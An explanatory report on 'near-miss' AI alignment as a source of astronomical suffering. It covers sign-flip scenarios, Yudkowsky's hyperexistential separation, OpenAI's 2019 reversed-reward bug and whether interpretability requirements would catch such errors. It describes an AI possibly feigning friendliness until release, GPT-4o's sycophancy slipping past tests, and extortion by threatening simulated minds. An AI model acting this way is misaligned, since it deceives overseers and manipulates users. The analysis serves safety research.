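# Near-miss alignment as a suffering risk, and whether interpretability requirements make it likelier

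## What a near miss is and what it means to require understanding

AI alignment is the field that tries to give AI systems the goals people intend. Most writing about alignment failure is about human extinction, or about people permanently losing control of the future to machines. A smaller literature considers the possibility that an AI system might end up with goals that closely resemble human values but contain an error, which might lead it to produce suffering on an enormous scale. Writers in this literature call such a system a near miss.

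Some safety researchers want AI developers to show that they understand how a model works before they release it or build a more capable one. It is unclear whether such a rule would make near misses rarer. A developer who understood a model might find a small error in its goals in time to fix it. But the rule might also stop models whose goals are plainly wrong while letting through those whose goals are slightly wrong, and it might give developers better tools for giving a model human values, which they might then get slightly wrong.

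### Suffering risks

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an outcome with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. Suffering could reach this scale if humanity settles space. The paper cites estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. With so many minds, even a small fraction in hellish conditions would outweigh every atrocity and disease in history. Many of these minds would run on computers, and *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* (DiGiovanni) acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether such minds could suffer.

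An s-risk doesn't have to make the future bad overall. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives the example of an s-risk that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones.

Sotala and Gloor argue that a risk merits work if its outcome is severe, its probability is reasonable and people can do something about it. On severity they start from individual lives. In a survey they cite, most hospital patients with serious illnesses rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. If a person can face a fate worse than death, they reason, a civilisation can face one worse than extinction. They describe three such outcomes:

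- an astronomical suffering outcome, in which perhaps only a fraction of the population suffers, but the population is so large that this fraction outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history;
- a net suffering outcome, in which at some point in time more people live mostly miserable lives than mostly happy ones; and
- a pan-generational net suffering outcome, in which that balance holds across everyone who will ever live.

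A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering as equal and opposite, might accept an astronomical or net suffering outcome if it brought even more happiness elsewhere or later, but would always want to avoid a pan-generational one. Concern about s-risks therefore does not require an unusual ethical theory, although the amount of concern varies a good deal with the theory.

The case on probability is weaker. Sotala and Gloor point to the mixed record of technology, which brought factory farming (about 68 billion animals slaughtered in 2012) along with its benefits, and to competitive pressures that can force people to give up things they value. They also report counterarguments, for instance that people are mostly lazy rather than cruel, so cruel practices should disappear once something more efficient comes along. They give no figure, but in their abstract they rate s-risks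 as about as likely as extinction. DiGiovanni, writing later, concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that there are many routes to an s-risk, so the chance that at least one comes about could be fairly high even if each is improbable. The arithmetic is correct, but it yields no estimate until somebody can assign probabilities to the routes.

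Sotala and Gloor observe that fully aligning an AI with human values may require getting a very large number of details right. Giving it goals that only rule out the worst futures seems much easier to them. One of their suggestions is a fallback goal, a simpler and less ambitious aim that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety criteria.

DiGiovanni's guide, which the Center on Long-Term Risk publishes, groups s-risks by how they come about. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing another goal when an efficient way of reaching it involves mass suffering, as it did under slavery. Agential s-risks arise when an intelligent being causes suffering on purpose, out of sadism, as retribution or as a tactic in a conflict. Natural s-risks involve no agent, and the usual example is the suffering of wild animals, repeated on other planets where nobody intervenes. DiGiovanni places near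 misses in the agential group, since an AI with a corrupted goal could pursue suffering deliberately, but some near misses fit the incidental group better. An AI that fills planets with minds it mistakenly classes as happy is not trying to hurt anyone, so by the guide's own definition that suffering would be incidental.

### Why people rank the same outcome differently

People with a suffering-focused view put preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness or keeping humanity in existence. People with an extinction-focused view judge AI policy mainly by whether it lowers the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control. The two groups can disagree about which of two futures is better.

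In one possible future, humanity dies out and the universe stays empty. In another, 10²⁰ people live across many galaxies, 99% of them with very good lives and 1% in constant misery. Lukas Gloor uses the same split for what he calls a "flawed paradise" in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*. The 1% in misery are 10¹⁸ people, more than a hundred million times Earth's present population.

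Sotala and Gloor score a predominantly happy life as +1, a predominantly unhappy life as −1 and no life as 0. The populated future is then worth 0.98 × 10²⁰, far more than the empty one. If each miserable life instead counts *w* times as heavily as a happy one, the total becomes (0.99 − 0.01*w*) × 10²⁰, and the empty universe is better once *w* is greater than 99. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls *w* a person's "normative exchange rate" between happiness and suffering. Gloor roughly estimates that a rate of 100 or perhaps 1,000, applied to extreme suffering and the best possible happiness, is high enough to make preventing bad futures the main practical priority. Some people hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, so for them no finite value of *w* is large enough.

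People with an extinction-focused view don't need to make this calculation. They think policy should prevent an empty universe, and they count a populated one as a success even if it has a terrible problem left to solve. One argument for this position is that survival preserves options, because later generations can think harder about ethics and then decide whether to settle space at all. Gloor replies that careful and compassionate people would already have averted most bad outcomes in any future they controlled. He therefore places most of the expected suffering in futures where such people never get control and the option is worth little. He grants that the argument has some force, and he says that people with suffering-focused views should not increase extinction risks and should look for measures that both sides can support.

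The difference between the views matters more when both futures are failures. Suppose one AI kills everyone and covers the galaxies with machinery, and another takes control and fills them with suffering minds. From an extinction-focused standpoint, both belong in the same category because people have lost control for good, but from a suffering-focused standpoint, the second may be astronomically worse. A policy that turned the first kind of failure into the second, one for one, would therefore look roughly neutral to someone counting extinctions and losses of control, and disastrous to someone counting suffering.

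*Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a shift in focus over the last few years, among people who give great weight to the far future, towards AI risks other than extinction. One possible cause Hutchinson lists is that alignment now seems more promising than it did, though she is unsure how much to make of the change.

### Wide misses, near misses and success

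A near miss is an AI whose goals are close to human values but wrong in a way that matters. A wide miss is an AI whose goals have almost nothing to do with human values. The standard example of a wide miss is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible out of whatever matter it can reach. A success is an AI whose goals match human values well enough that the remaining errors do no great harm.

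Sotala and Gloor discuss near misses under the name "flawed realization", a term they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They have in mind an AI that learns human values from evidence about what people have valued. That evidence includes the views of people in Victorian London who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth on the grounds that it might cause women to have improper dreams, which they considered more important to avoid than the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to such values would have learned something real about human beings, but could still build a world that put propriety ahead of avoiding suffering.

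Whether an outcome is a success or a near miss depends on whose values are used to judge it. Gloor would loosely count an AI that faithfully carries out the wishes of hateful or careless creators as a near miss. Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, go further and argue that an AI aligned with society's present values could preserve and amplify that society's moral blind spots. Someone who thinks most people care too little about animals or digital minds will therefore count as near misses some outcomes that others consider successes.

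In this report, a near miss is an attempt to align an AI that falls just short of its target and may cause a great deal of harm because it came so close. Brian Tomasik uses the term this way in a 2018 essay on the website Reducing Suffering, citing the dictionary meaning of something that falls just short of success. The term can mislead because it means almost the reverse in accident safety, where a near miss is an incident in which nobody is hurt but someone easily could have been, such as two aircraft passing too close.

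Suffering requires minds, and an AI whose goals give weight to what happens to minds is more likely to create them. A paperclip maximiser has no reason to create minds that suffer unless doing so helps it make paperclips. An AI with nearly human values might create vast numbers of minds because its goals treat their existence as good. If it is wrong about what makes their lives go well, it repeats the mistake in every one of them. DiGiovanni adds that most possible goals are indifferent to suffering, so most alignment failures should not produce an AI that seeks it. But a training process that almost succeeds makes suffering an important factor in the AI's decisions, and an error can then make the AI seek to increase suffering instead of reducing it.

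A wide miss could also cause suffering. An AI indifferent to suffering might build workers that feel pain, if pain proved an efficient way to control them, or run simulations detailed enough to contain conscious beings. Gloor thinks the great majority of flawed attempts to give an AI human values would lead to no more suffering than a typical wide miss. He is concerned about a small share of cases that could turn out exceptionally badly.

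### Interpretability and understanding requirements

Most advanced AI models are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long series of numerical operations. Training sets the weights, the numbers that govern these operations, and reading through billions of them does not reveal what the model will do or why. Interpretability methods examine a network's weights and internal activity, not only its outputs, to work out what it computes. In a typical study, researchers record the activity while the network handles chosen inputs and look for a pattern that accompanies some concept. They then strengthen or suppress the pattern to see whether the output changes as expected. *Giving AIs safe motivations* lists interpretability among its "transparency tools", which deal with a model's internal cognition, and distinguishes these from a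 "behavioral science" of AI, which deals with what the model does.

An understanding requirement is a rule that a developer must show a set level of understanding of a model before deploying it or building a more capable one. Under such a rule, a company that wanted to start work on a model's successor would have to explain why the current model behaves as it does and produce evidence that the explanation is right, even if the model had done well on tests. If the company could not do this, it would have to study the model further, change it or wait. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a standard along these lines in 2023. In a follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?*, he argues that behavioural tests may well be adequate for measuring a model's capabilities, but that judging whether it is aligned probably requires evidence about its internal mechanisms.

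Research on near misses and research on understanding requirements have developed largely separately. Tomasik's essay does not discuss interpretability. DiGiovanni's guide mentions it once, as something that preventing misalignment in general may require, and does not connect it with near misses. Sotala and Gloor recommend fallback goals and research into the nature of suffering, but not inspecting trained networks. In the work on understanding requirements, Hubinger's proposal was motivated by concern about models that deceive their testers. Leighton and Veldran argue that AI governance as a whole has largely overlooked large-scale suffering. There appears to be no published estimate of how an understanding requirement would change the chance of a near miss, so any answer has to be inferred from work done for other reasons. That answer depends on three narrower questions.

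A goal unrelated to human welfare might stand out when researchers look inside a model, but one based on a slightly wrong idea of human welfare might look very much like the goal the developer wanted. If a required test catches the first kind much more reliably than the second, near misses will make up a larger share of the models that pass, even if the total number of bad models falls.

When a model fails the test, developers could abandon the model and start again with a different method, or they could adjust it and retest it until it passes. Adjusting it is cheaper, but may remove whatever the test detects while leaving the rest of the fault in place.

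Understanding a model may make it easier to give it specific values, since researchers who can find a trait inside a network can sometimes change it too. Gloor warns that progress in alignment could shift failures from goals very far from human values to goals that are slightly off, and better understanding might contribute to that shift. Better understanding might also let developers correct the last errors, or deliberately leave human values out of a model.

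## A reversed sign: the thought experiment and OpenAI's 2019 training bug

The simplest near miss to describe is an AI whose goals are right in every detail except their sign. In his essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines an AI that contains a perfect copy of humanity's utility function *V*, a rule that scores every possible future, with higher scores for better ones. People tell the AI to maximise *V*. A cosmic ray then strikes its memory and changes *V* to −*V*, so the AI works towards the future that humanity would score lowest. It spreads through every galaxy it can reach and fills them with torment. Tomasik calls this scenario SignFlip. He presents it as a toy example, hopes it is unrealistic, and assumes only for the sake of argument that humanity has a single coherent *V*.

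The harm grows with the accuracy of *V*. Reversing the goal of a paperclip maximiser gives an AI that avoids paperclips. Reversing a rough sketch of human values gives a more harmful AI, but only an AI with an exact account of what people care about can find the exact worst case. Tomasik argues that a campaigner who persuades humanity to care about insects makes an ordinary future better for them, but also makes astronomical numbers of tormented ants and cockroaches more likely in SignFlip.

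He finds a small parallel in the 2016 US presidential election. Charles Delavan, who worked on IT for Hillary Clinton's campaign, meant to tell a colleague that a suspicious email was "illegitimate". He typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the account of the campaign's chairman. Either a correct reply or gibberish would have done no harm.

### The one-in-a-million calculation

Tomasik uses SignFlip to ask whether people who want to reduce suffering should try to build that concern into an AI. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that could be created. An AI that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth, while a flipped one creates as much suffering as it can. Let *d* be the default share of possible suffering, here 10⁻⁶, and *p* the probability of a flip. If the AI's goals include concern for suffering, the expected share is *p* × 1 + (1 −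 *p*) × 0, which is *p*. If they don't, it is *d*. Including the concern therefore increases expected suffering if *p* is greater than *d*, which here means a flip probability above one in a million.

Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and has no overall verdict. He suspects that concern for suffering does good among people who can research such problems, but he is less sure that writing it explicitly into an AI would help.

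He chose the figure of one millionth for illustration, and the threshold depends on it. If the default future held a thousandth of the possible suffering, a flip would have to be likelier than one in a thousand to outweigh the benefit. An AI that cares about suffering might remove only a fraction *f* of the default amount, which would lower the threshold. A flipped AI might reach only a fraction *m* of the maximum, perhaps because its copy of *V* was inexact or because others resisted it, which would raise the threshold. The threshold then becomes roughly *f* × *d* / *m*, where *d* is the default suffering as a fraction of the maximum. If *d* is one millionth, the threshold is one in two million when *f* is one half and *m* is 1, and one in ten thousand when *f* is 1 and *m* is one hundredth.

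The comparison also depends on the assumption that an AI without this concern would be safe from a flip, which is true only if its goals give no weight to suffering at all. Tomasik points out that a classical utilitarian AI has the same worst case as one that only opposes suffering. The exception is what he calls positive utilitarianism, the view that happiness alone matters. Its worst case is a universe without happiness, which could be empty. An AI with this goal would still be dangerous, since it might fill the universe with minds built on a slightly wrong idea of happiness and give their misery no weight. But ordinary human values include a strong objection to pain, so almost any attempt to copy them into an AI runs the risk that Tomasik describes.

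The sum also leaves out happiness, and anyone who values happiness has much more to gain from an AI that works as intended. Tomasik adds that people who want more of something rare lose little from a reversal, because little of it exists, whereas people who want less of something rare could see it increase enormously.

The probability *p* is the least certain quantity. Programmers often get signs wrong, but for SignFlip, such a mistake would also have to survive every check and direct an AI powerful enough to reshape galaxies.

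### Keeping an AI's design away from the worst outcomes

Error-correcting memory would correct errors caused by cosmic rays, and Tomasik suggests that independent teams could each specify the utility function to guard against human mistakes. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky looks for designs in which a mistake would do less damage. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on the alignment reference website Arbital, he defines a hyperexistential risk as one whose outcome is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that developers should keep an AI's design well away from any design that carries such a risk, a principle called hyperexistential separation.

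Suppose developers could write down *V* exactly but were not certain they could make an AI pursue it. An AI that maximises *V* differs from one that maximises −*V* by a single minus sign. Once the developers have put *V* into the machine, a small accident that flips the sign could produce the worst possible AI.

Extortion could have a similar result without any accident. If another powerful agent wants a concession from the AI, its most effective threat is to bring about the future that *V* scores lowest. Giving in to avoid that future encourages agents to make more such threats, which could make that future more likely because some agents might carry them out.

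One apparent remedy is to give the AI a harmless outcome to avoid above all others. Its utility function becomes *U* = *V* + *W*, where *W* imposes an enormous penalty if a piece of paper exists with a particular string of characters that nobody would write by chance. While the AI works properly, no such paper exists and *W* makes no difference. If the sign of *U* flips, the AI maximises −*V* − *W*. The penalty in *W* is the largest available, so the AI covers the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. Someone trying to extort the AI would likewise threaten to print the paper.

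Yudkowsky thinks this patch would fail because the AI would remove it when designing a successor. The AI would see that the only reason for anyone to produce the paper is that *W* ranks it as the worst thing possible. A successor without *W* would run almost no risk of the paper being produced and would do just as well on *V*, so an AI maximizing *U* would have a reason to leave *W* out. The successor would then pursue *V* alone, and a flipped sign would be as dangerous as it was without the patch.

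He then considers a repair in which *W* penalises some event that people don't care about but that would otherwise happen at least once in the history of the universe. Dropping *W* would now be worse by the standard of *U*, because the successor would let the event happen. But the penalty is hard to weight. It has to be light enough that a working AI spends only a little effort on avoiding the event and doesn't neglect *V*, yet heavy enough to draw a flipped AI away from causing torment.

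Even a well-weighted *W* protects against only some errors. If a fault reverses *V* before the AI adds *W*, the AI maximises −*V* + *W*, so it seeks torment and still avoids the decoy. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, has suggested a different construction. Let *U* run from 0 to 1, let *X* be some trivial feature of the world that the AI can set to 1 or −1, and have the AI maximise *X* × *U*. An AI maximising this product sets *X* to 1, and an AI minimising it sets *X* to −1, but both make *U* as large as they can. Reversing the whole goal therefore does no harm, but the construction doesn't protect against a mistake inside *U*, such as a term that scores pain as good.

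Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to leave the dangerous information out of the AI. An early AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid affecting the world except in ways its operators had approved, so nobody would have to describe the worst effects to it. If the sign of its goal flipped, it might still kill everyone, but the goal wouldn't specify anything worse. He also advises against giving an early AI the goal of learning human values in general, because any information sufficient to work out *V* is also sufficient to work out its minimum. If the AI learns from labelled examples, he suggests giving death and fates worse than death the same "bad" label.

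He asks for less distance from ordinary catastrophes. In his view, any AI powerful enough to save the world is inevitably close to one that could destroy it, just as a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is close to one that gets −34. Engineers can only try to prevent the errors that lead from one to the other. Futures worse than death are a much smaller target because few goals single them out, so he thinks it is feasible to stay far away from them.

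Two readers objected in comments under the article. One pointed out that an AI that treats death and worse fates alike would have no reason to choose death when those are the only options, and wouldn't help a severely ill person who begs to die. The other doubted that any method could learn what people value without learning just as much about what they disvalue, because finding out that someone values freedom from pain means comparing it with pain. This second objection is stronger for language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including detailed accounts of torture. But Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with what an AI's goal refers to, and a model could learn what torture is without having a goal that refers to it. A developer who relied on that distinction would need a way to check it inside a trained network.

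### What happened at OpenAI

A sign error of this kind occurred at OpenAI in 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes it in a short passage on lessons learned. The researchers were training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People read four continuations and chose the best. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a separate network that gives higher scores to text it predicts people will prefer. They then had GPT-2 write continuations and used reinforcement learning to adjust its weights so that high-scoring ones became more likely.

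A model that trains on the score alone tends to find strings of words that score well but mean nothing. In a test run without any protection against this, GPT-2 produced text along the lines of "easily easily easily!" The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the original model's way of writing:

*R* = *r* − *β* log(*π*/*ρ*)

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *π* is the probability that the model in training gives a piece of text, *ρ* is the probability that the original model gives the same text, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model in training has moved from the original.

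While reorganising the code, somebody introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, because *r* − *βK* (where *K* is the logarithm) becomes −*r* + *βK*, which rewards the model both for unhappy text and for writing unlike a normal language model. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals cancelled out for that term, so the model trained on −*r* − *βK*. It was rewarded for text that people would reject and still penalised for text that didn't read like natural language. OpenAI has not published the faulty code. The pseudonymous Writer, in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, thinks it plausible that someone deleted a single minus sign from code that both parts of the calculation used.

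The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful. Explicit text therefore scored very low, and the model with the reversed reward quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They say that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, would have allowed any labeller to halt the run.

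Ziegler and colleagues call the result "maximally bad output", but it was bad only by the reward model's standard. Explicit prose is far from the worst thing a language model could write, and it ranked lowest because of how the labellers' instructions were worded. The bug reversed a crude proxy for one narrow preference, not anything like *V*. The data were also noisy, since two labellers choosing among the same four continuations agreed on the best one only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The model still learned to write, fluently and reliably, what people had rejected. An AI can evidently pursue the opposite of a goal competently even when the goal is roughly specified, although it would need a much better specification to find the worst outcome.

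The episode also supports the Arbital reader who doubted that an AI could learn values without learning disvalues. Labellers picked only the best of four continuations and never marked the worst. The reward model still learned which were worst, because training lowered the scores of the continuations labellers didn't pick.

The paper's formula for the reward model's loss is itself missing a minus sign. Training normally minimizes a loss, but the formula as printed gives the log-probability of the labellers' choice, which training should maximize.

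### Whether developers would notice

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a summary for general readers, also described the bug. In 2020 the bug prompted a debate on LessWrong, a forum where many people interested in AI alignment post. The debate, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, began when a reader asked whether such outcomes could still count as extremely unlikely after a major AI company had made this mistake.

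Several participants thought developers would catch such a crude error. One argued that people building advanced AI already look out for reversed signs, and that a reversal would lead to the worst case only if everything else about the AI were almost perfect. On this view, the greater danger is a subtle flaw that nobody spots. Another participant said that developers would turn the system off, because it wouldn't learn quickly enough to stop them. This participant believed that OpenAI had done so in 2019, but the training run had finished before anyone noticed the bug.

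That commenter considered a "blank-slate" AI, one that starts with no knowledge and trains on the reverse of the intended goal. They thought it would most likely fail to learn anything, and put the chance that it would kill everyone before people noticed a problem at under one in a million. Someone else first put the chance of a catastrophe from such a bug at roughly 1 in 3,000, then lowered it to about 1 in 30,000 after reading this argument. The two people's final estimates fall on opposite sides of Tomasik's threshold of one in a million. Neither can settle his question, because both are guesses and the lower one is for an AI killing everyone, not filling galaxies with suffering. The first commenter also warned against acting on a number chosen mainly out of discomfort with smaller ones.

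The reassuring estimate depends heavily on the assumption that training starts from a blank slate. GPT-2 could already write fluent English before it was trained on the reversed reward. The KL penalty preserved that ability while the reward changed how the model used it. Developers still generally train language models broadly first, then towards particular behaviour. The commenter accepted that a reversal seemed possible if people inserted a goal into an already very capable AI that took the goal literally, but doubted that AI development would go that way. Adjusting a trained language model is closer to inserting a literal goal than to starting from nothing, though it is not the same.

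The order of training also affects whether a reversed AI could hide the problem. The original questioner asked whether such an AI might pretend to be friendly until its release. The respondent answered that an AI needs time to learn how to deceive, so the mistake would show first, unless the AI had its abilities before it received its goal.

During the debate, the questioner came to worry more about errors that arise after deployment, when some systems keep learning from new data. A programmer might change the meaning of a yes/no setting in a database but forget to update one of the programs that reads it, so that the system trains towards the opposite of its target. Tests done before release would not catch this error. Developers would have other safeguards, but so do operators of complex systems in other industries, and disasters still happen there when several safeguards fail together.

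A sign could also reverse in just one component. Most such errors would probably break the system or make it behave strangely, and one participant explained why by comparing an AI to a forum that sorts comments by score. Reversing the sort order would put the worst comments first, but if only the effect of an upvote were reversed, comments with no votes would come first, which is odd but not the worst result. Some components matter more, though. If the part of a goal that deals with pain had the wrong sign, much of the AI's behaviour could still look normal.

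A commenter in the same thread thought that a local error could determine a powerful AI's behavior only if developers ran no checksums, which automatically detect accidental changes to data. The commenter also doubted that people would let a single network trained by reinforcement learning run the world. Checksums would catch an error caused by a cosmic ray, but they would not have caught the 2019 bug, because the computer stored and ran the code exactly as the programmer had written it.

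Subtler errors in a reward do reach users. In lecture slides on training models with human feedback, Lambert describes OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards. The model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in trials preferred it to the previous version. Expert testers said something felt off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model. A fully reversed reward would have made the model worse on those tests and driven trial users away, but this error made it more pleasing, so the same checks encouraged OpenAI to release it.

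### Whether inspecting the model would help

None of these writers tests whether interpretability would reveal a reversed sign, but the OpenAI bug suggests a partial answer. In 2019 the reward model and GPT-2 were separate networks, and the bug was in the training code. Someone who inspected only the reward model might have found nothing wrong, because it scored happy text highly and explicit text poorly, as the researchers wanted. Inspecting GPT-2 itself could have exposed the fault, but so would reading a page of its output. For an error this obvious, having someone awake to check samples would have been easier and at least as reliable.

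Interpretability would be more useful if an AI were capable enough to behave well during tests and pursue −*V* later. An AI needs an accurate picture of human values whether it maximises *V* or −*V*, so both would pass a test for that picture alone. Researchers would have to find out whether the AI uses the picture to promote those values or to work against them. For example, they could strengthen its internal representation of suffering while it compares two plans, and see whether it becomes more or less likely to choose the plan that causes suffering. This resembles using steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that strengthen or weaken a trait depending on their sign. The test would work only if researchers could locate the right representation, and if the AI used it the same way during the test as afterwards.

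If developers were required to understand a model only before releasing it, they would also miss a later reversal unless they repeated the inspection after every change to the model or its training data. By Tomasik's reasoning, a later reversal would do more damage if what they learned had helped them specify *V* more precisely.

A partial reversal would be harder to find. Suppose an AI's goal had the right sign for human suffering but the wrong sign for the suffering of animals or simulated people. An inspector who tested its response to human suffering would see it choose the kinder plan every time, and would miss the fault unless they also tested its response to the suffering of animals and simulated people.

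## Minds built on a slightly wrong idea of happiness

MisconfiguredMinds is the second near miss in Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering. People ask an AI to fill all the space it can reach with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI tries to do this, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the brains it creates are a little abnormal. They might suffer from depression, anxiety, schizophrenia or some other severe mental illness, and have very bad lives. Tomasik considers this scenario perhaps slightly more realistic than SignFlip, which involves a reversed sign, though still too simple.

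The suffering here is a by-product, whereas in SignFlip it is the AI's aim, so Tomasik expects it to be vastly less dense, though the total could still be astronomical. If a reversed goal caused ten thousand times as much suffering as a wrong idea of happiness, the wrong idea would have to be ten thousand times as likely to account for the same amount of expected suffering. Tomasik gives no figure for either ratio.

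A wrong idea of happiness seems much easier to arrive at than a goal with the wrong sign. A sign can go wrong in only one way, while an account of happiness has many parts that can each be wrong in many ways. Sotala and Gloor discuss the Anna Karenina principle, which holds that where many things have to go right, a single fault can be enough to cause failure. They apply it to the development of civilisation, but it may also hold for the design of a mind. They also cite findings that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones. On average, people never fully recover from disability, widowhood or divorce, while the lift from a marriage or a new job fades almost completely. An AI that gave good and bad events equal weight might design lives that it rated as balanced but that were miserable to live.

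The error would also be hard to see. OpenAI's reversed reward produced text that anyone could recognise as wrong. But an AI with a slightly wrong idea of happiness could behave helpfully throughout, and if people asked how the minds it had built were doing, it could sincerely answer that they were happy.

As in SignFlip, wider moral concern could make the outcome worse. Tomasik notes that a cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so an AI might be able to simulate roughly 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. Someone who thinks a cow's suffering matters a tenth as much as a person's would then count 2.8 times as much suffering in a future full of badly made cows as in one full of badly made people. Tomasik calls his calculation crude, since the computing power needed to simulate a brain may depend on something other than its neurons. Concern for digital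 minds could have a larger effect if computers can support many more minds than biology can.

### Comparison with a paperclip maximiser

A paperclip maximiser could cause suffering through its workers or its simulations. Sotala and Gloor use the term "suffering subroutines" for workers or internal programs that can feel pain. They reason that evolution seems to have arrived at pain because it guides behaviour well. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson suggests that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration that build skills and relationships. Drawing on her work, Sotala and Gloor speculate that fear would help an AI keep its workers obedient but joy would be of little use, so the workers might suffer with nothing to offset it.

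Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of conscious beings inside an AI's simulations. An AI might simulate people to study human psychology, then delete them. It might rerun the evolution of life on Earth, including all the suffering of wild animals. It might also extort a rival that cares about suffering by threatening to torment simulated minds.

How much suffering this would involve depends on what suffering requires. If simple algorithms can suffer, a paperclip maximiser could create huge numbers of suffering programs without trying. Sotala and Gloor observe that such programs would be less common if suffering required something more specific, such as a particular kind of self-model. Near misses would then look worse compared with a paperclip maximiser, because an AI trying to create happy people would give them human-like self-models on purpose.

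Tomasik is not sure that near misses are worse overall, for two reasons. First, the AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid the very worst agonies, such as being tortured or eaten alive, whereas nothing in a paperclip maximiser's goals would stop it from simulating such agonies whenever the results were useful. Second, he thinks many near-miss AIs would have a distorted idea of sentience, the capacity to feel, and would therefore create far fewer sentient beings than an AI that fully shared human values.

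The first reason applies only to minds that the AI recognises as worth protecting. Sotala and Gloor point out that an AI programmed to care only about humans might be indifferent to suffering in its subroutines and simulations. Such a near-miss AI could fill space with defective people while using workers that feel pain. Even an AI with a classical utilitarian goal might use such workers. By one of Bostrom's estimates, 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for every second that settling space is delayed, and an AI that took this literally might not wait to develop workers that couldn't suffer.

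The second reason compares near misses with success, so it doesn't show that a near miss would involve less suffering than a paperclip maximiser. An AI with a distorted idea of sentience could fill planets with harmless machinery that it mistook for feeling beings, but it could also overlook beings that do feel, and it would then have no reason to spare them.

Tomasik has no firm opinion on the comparison. He thinks SignFlip and similar but more realistic errors could be so devastating that near misses are the more dangerous kind of failure, even if such errors are rare. On this reasoning, MisconfiguredMinds is a much weaker reason than SignFlip to worry about near misses.

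### How the ranking depends on ethics

Negative utilitarians count only suffering, strictly positive utilitarians count only happiness, and classical utilitarians weigh the two against each other. Suppose a near-miss AI creates 10²⁰ minds. If its error is mild, 70% of them have mostly happy lives and 30% mostly unhappy ones. If its error is severe, all of them are unhappy. Suppose also that a paperclip maximiser creates 10¹⁵ workers, all unhappy. All these population figures are invented for illustration. A happy life scores +1 and an unhappy one −1, as in Sotala and Gloor's simplified calculus.

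| Outcome | Negative utilitarian | Classical utilitarian | Strictly positive utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss, mild error | −3 × 10¹⁹ | +4 × 10¹⁹ | +7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Near miss, severe error | −10²⁰ | −10²⁰ | 0 |
| Paperclip maximiser | −10¹⁵ | −10¹⁵ | 0 |

A negative utilitarian would prefer the paperclip maximiser to either near miss. A classical utilitarian would prefer it only to the severe one, and a strictly positive utilitarian would never prefer it. But the table gives every unhappy life the same weight. If each worker's agony were 100,000 times as bad as the misery of a defective mind, the paperclip maximiser would score −10²⁰ on both the negative and classical views. That would equal the score of the severe near miss and be worse than that of the mild one, so even a negative utilitarian could prefer some near misses.

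The choice of theory also affects which goal is safest to give an AI. Tomasik argues that a negative utilitarian goal best avoids MisconfiguredMinds, because an AI with that goal wouldn't try to fill space with happy minds, while one with a classical or positive utilitarian goal probably would. If the goal's sign were reversed, however, the strictly positive goal would be safest, so none of the three is safest against both errors. People focused on preventing extinction also could not accept a negative utilitarian AI, since an empty universe would satisfy its goal perfectly.

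### More realistic examples

One forum commenter doubted that developers who had done, say, 95% of the necessary alignment research would be at all likely to end up with either of Tomasik's examples, SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds, and asked for a more realistic one.

Something like the instruction in MisconfiguredMinds has had a serious advocate. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) recounts that Hibbard, in a 2002 book, proposed programming a superintelligence to maximise human happiness, and that a critic asked how the program would judge its own success. But developers don't give today's language models a single goal of that kind, so a convincing reply to the commenter has to start from something closer to current practice.

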